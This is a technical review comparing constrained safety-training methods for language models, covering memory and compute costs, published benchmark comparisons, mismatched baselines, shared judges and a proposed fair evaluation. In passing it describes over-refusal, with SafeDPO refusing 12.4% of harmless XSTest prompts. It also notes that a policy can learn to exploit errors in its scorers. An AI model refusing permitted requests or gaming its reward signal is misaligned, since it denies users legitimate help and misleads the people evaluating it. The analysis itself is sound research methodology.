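Training a model takes much more memory than running it, so the number of models alone is a poor guide to memory use. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen model takes two. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is about 112 GB for training and 14 GB for running.

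Primal-dual PPO trains three models and keeps three frozen, so it needs about 380 GB of memory, not counting what it uses for the text it is processing. DPO needs about 126 GB. The critics account for most of the difference, and constrained GRPO, which has no critics, would need about 154 GB.

Du and colleagues count three trained models for Safe RLHF and two for their primal-dual DPO. They leave out the critics, so their count understates the memory savings. They ran most of their experiments on a single GH200 GPU with 96 GB, presumably by moving some optimiser state to CPU memory. They report that Beaver-v3 needed eight A800 GPUs with 80 GB each.

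Huang and colleagues were able to use a cheaper 48 GB A6000 GPU because they trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA also works with PPO, so their use of a cheaper GPU is not evidence in favor of computing λ in advance.

Published running times are scarce:

| Training | Hardware | Time | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
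| MoCAN or PECAN, 7 billion parameters | One A6000 | About 15 hours per model | Huang and colleagues, own runs |
| Constrained PPO against overoptimization, GPT-2 | One A100 | 20 hours per run | Moskovitz and colleagues, as cited by Huang and colleagues |
| Safe RLHF, 7 billion parameters | Eight A800s | 40 to 60 hours | Estimate by Huang and colleagues |
| Adaptive stage of primal-dual DPO, 7 billion parameters | Four GH200s | Under one hour | Du and colleagues, own runs |

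None of these times comes from running two methods on the same model and hardware. Huang and colleagues claim that their methods cut running time by at least 25%, based on 15 hours versus 20. But the 20-hour run trained GPT-2, a far smaller model, to write lines of dialogue. To estimate the time for Safe RLHF, they doubled or tripled those 20 hours to allow for a larger dataset, but didn't adjust for a larger model. They also extrapolated from a single GPU, so the estimate can't be multiplied by eight to give GPU hours.

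They also argue that primal-dual methods must solve a full optimisation problem each time they update λ. This is roughly true of Constrained DPO, but Safe RLHF takes only small policy steps between updates.

Total training time depends as much on the number of budgets as on the length of each run. If every DPO run took 15 hours, PECAN would need 45 hours for its first budget, which is within the range estimated for Safe RLHF. For eight budgets, the number of margins that Huang and colleagues tested, MoCAN would take 120 hours, stepwise alignment 135 and PECAN 150. Stepwise alignment with merging would take 30 hours for any number of budgets, plus the time to sample from each merged model.

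The time for the adaptive stage of primal-dual DPO comes on top of the two DPO runs before it.

### Published comparisons

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 compare two or more methods directly:

| Source | Methods compared | Test and judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Eight methods, on Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts; released Beaver scorers and GPT-4 | Beaver-v3 first, adaptive primal-dual DPO second, merged stepwise alignment and fixed-λ primal-dual DPO about level behind them |
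| *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* | Plain and optimistic primal-dual PPO, on Alpaca-7B | The Beaver scorers used in training | Optimistic version better on reward and cost |
| Kim and colleagues | SafeDPO and other safety-trained models | 250 harmless XSTest prompts | SafeDPO refused 12.4%, the others 1% to 4% |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Fixed penalty and stepwise alignment | 1,172 prompts; learned reward, rescaled | Similar number of safe responses, reward of 0.62 against 0.43 |
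| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* | HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, on Llama-3.2-3B | 100 prompts; GPT-4 | HC-RLHF preferred by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness |
| Chittepu and colleagues | RAD with power weighting and Safe RLHF, on Qwen2.5-3B | BeaverTails; cost model, three seeds | 96% safe responses against 93%, similar reward |
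| *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* | Decoding methods and fine-tuned models, at 3 billion parameters | BeaverTails; learned scorers | Best-of-20 the best method without training, and close to the fine-tuned models |

Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, so results that count against their own method deserve extra weight. Du and colleagues concede that Beaver-v3 did better than their methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, and Kim and colleagues' results show that their method, SafeDPO, refuses too often.

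Du and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, but their adaptive method's second-place ranking is doubtful because it conflicts with their own results for different budgets.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also reports that human evaluators preferred its model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The 70-point Elo gain it gives is the same result, since a 60% win rate corresponds to 70 points. The researchers assembled the test set themselves from jailbreaks, role play, indirect requests and similar prompts. Human preference is better evidence than a learned score, but results on another group's test set would be more convincing.

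### Weak or mismatched baselines

How Safe RLHF compares with other methods depends on which of its released models is used. Liu and colleagues, Wachi and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all reported better results than Beaver-v1, the first-round model. Du and colleagues compared their method with Beaver-v3 and did worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. Beaver-v3 had two more rounds of labels and red-teaming than Beaver-v1 and a stricter budget, so it had better data than the offline methods.

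Huang and colleagues also compared MoCAN models trained at eight values of λ with a single Safe RLHF model, Beaver-v1, which someone else had trained for a different budget. They found that MoCAN gave the best safety at any given level of helpfulness, but even if the two methods were equally good, a single model would usually fall below the best of eight. Their DPO baselines also have problems. One sample answer from the harmlessness-only model with β = 0.01 begins "I how to to suggest", so that baseline had lost some fluency.

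Running a baseline's published code does not make the comparison fair either. Du and colleagues took the released models for Beaver-v3 and the two versions of stepwise alignment, then reran SafeDPO and PECAN with their original settings. The learning rates were very different:

| Method | Learning rate | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 0.000001 | All |
| DPO on harmlessness pairs | 0.00001 | All |
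| Stepwise alignment | 0.00002 | All |
| Primal-dual DPO | 0.00003 | All |
| PECAN | 0.0005 | LoRA matrices only |

The PECAN learning rate is not directly comparable, because LoRA usually needs a higher one. But SafeDPO's learning rate was one-thirtieth of that for primal-dual DPO. Kim and colleagues had chosen it for a model with an extra stage of supervised fine-tuning, which Du and colleagues left out so that all methods would start from the same model. Leaving out that stage was reasonable, but it may have left SafeDPO undertrained. Du and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's poor result to inefficient learning from the cost data, but their experiment can't separate that explanation from a low learning rate.

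The optimistic primal-dual experiment is one of the best-controlled comparisons in the table, because the optimistic and plain versions started from the same model and used the same data and scorers. Its weakness is that large steps made the plain version unstable, and a developer would avoid steps that large.

### Unequal levels of harm

A method can appear more helpful just because it allows more harmful responses. In Peng and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, stepwise alignment gained more reward than RePO but left far more responses unsafe, so how the two rank depends on how much helpfulness one is willing to give up for safety.

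Methods that use the same λ can still produce quite different rates of harm. Du and colleagues evaluated PECAN at λ = 3.2, stepwise alignment at λ = 4 and their own method at values from 1 to 4. PECAN multiplies λ by log-ratios from an imperfectly trained policy, while the other two methods use λ to set the KL strength of a DPO run. The trained policies also end up at different distances from their theoretical optima.

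The definition of harm also varies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* labelled any response with possible malicious uses as unsafe when building its cost model, whatever the user's stated purpose, so an accurate chemistry lesson could count as harmful. A method trained to this standard and one trained on the Safe RLHF labels have different targets, even if both have a budget of zero on their own scales.

### Judges that share the training signal

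The evaluations of MoCAN and optimistic primal-dual PPO reuse the Beaver scorers from training, so they can miss scorer errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Primal-dual DPO with a fixed λ is less exposed to this problem because it trains directly on human preference pairs. However, Du and colleagues evaluated it with scorers from the same project, so the training data and the scorers probably reflect some of the same annotator habits.

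Judging with GPT-4 avoids this overlap but has its own flaws. Huang and colleagues reused Wachi and colleagues' prompts for judging helpfulness and safety. The safety prompt opens with "Please help me evaluate the helpfulness and quality of the responses". It then lists 14 kinds of harm, but adds that an already safe response should try to offer more helpful information. A judge that follows these instructions will mix helpfulness into its safety ratings, which may be part of the reason safety and helpfulness ratings from GPT models tend to rise together.

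Du and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own GPT-4 prompts. The safer models also had higher helpfulness ratings, with no visible trade-off. They suggest that the test questions were sensitive, so GPT-4 rated safe answers as more helpful. Testing helpfulness on separate, harmless prompts would fix this part of the problem.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the test set. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to expose common misconceptions, both versions of primal-dual DPO beat every other method, including Beaver-v3. Du and colleagues scored the answers with the Beaver reward and cost models, not for truthfulness. Most TruthfulQA questions don't ask for dangerous help, so the result is little evidence about harm.

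### One training run on an old model

Most of the comparisons report a single training run per setting. Huang and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for MoCAN's safety gains, but they calculated them by resampling the evaluation results of one trained model. The intervals show how much the measured gain depends on the test responses, not how much it would vary between training runs. The spread between seeds in RAD's HarmBench results suggests that variation between runs can be larger than many of the differences that papers treat as improvements.

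Alpaca-7B is another limitation because it dates from 2023 and had almost no safety training, so nearly any sensible method makes it much safer. Newer assistants already refuse most openly harmful requests. Their remaining problems are disguised requests, unnecessary refusals and rare categories of harm, and a method that removes obvious harm efficiently may not be the best for these. The Llama and Qwen models in later studies are newer but even smaller, at about three billion parameters. Huang and colleagues expect their methods to scale to larger models without difficulty, but lacked the computing resources to test this.

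### Which rankings survive

The best-supported conclusion is that training on both helpfulness and harmlessness produces a less harmful model than training on helpfulness alone. This holds for PPO and DPO, for several starting models, and whether the judges are learned models, GPT-4 or humans.

There is also fair evidence that repeated rounds with fresh labels work better than a single pass over old data. In a comparison by Du and colleagues, who had good reason to hope for a different result, Beaver-v3 ranked first on PKU-SafeRLHF according to both the learned scorers and GPT-4. No offline method in that comparison had the same data, so the advantage could come entirely from the new labels and red-teaming, and the result does not show that PPO is better than DPO.

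Merging weights seems to improve stepwise alignment. Wachi and colleagues found that it gave a better trade-off, and the merged model also did better in Du and colleagues' evaluation. Both groups tested models released by Wachi and colleagues, so their agreement rules out a quirk of one judge as the explanation, but not a lucky training run.

Whether Safe RLHF or stepwise alignment is safer depends on the starting model. In Peng and colleagues' GPT-4 evaluations, stepwise alignment was safer on Alpaca-7B and Safe RLHF was safer on Llama-3.2-3B. SafeDPO's ranking is just as unsettled. Kim and colleagues found it extremely safe, but Du and colleagues found it among the weaker methods. MoCAN's small lead over PECAN comes from one study. There is no evidence that optimistic updates have an advantage at ordinary step sizes.

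### A fair test

All methods should start from the same recent model, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained for safety. They should use the same helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and the methods that need scorers should use the same ones. Methods that normally collect new labels between rounds could run twice, once with only the shared data and once with every method given the same number of new labels. This would separate the benefit of the algorithm from the benefit of the data.

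Each method would then get the same number of GPU hours, counting scorer training, sampling, hyperparameter searches and failed runs. A method that needs less compute could use the remaining hours for a wider search for λ or more seeds. Without this rule, a method that needs 20 attempts to find a stable setting appears to use as little compute as one that works the first time.

Methods should be compared at equal rates of harm. Researchers would tune each method until people judged, say, 10%, 5% and 2% of its responses to risky prompts harmful, then compare helpfulness and refusals on harmless prompts at each level. Matching the cost model's average score isn't enough, because methods with the same average can produce harmful responses at different rates. The labels used for tuning must also be separate from those used in the final test.

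The final test needs more human labels than most of these papers collected. Distinguishing a 10% harm rate from a 5% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 430 responses per method, and distinguishing 5% from 3% takes about 1,500. Spreading the labels over five training runs per method requires no extra annotation and shows how much the runs differ. Even then, if win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the test can't reliably separate two methods whose win rates are less than about 9 points apart.
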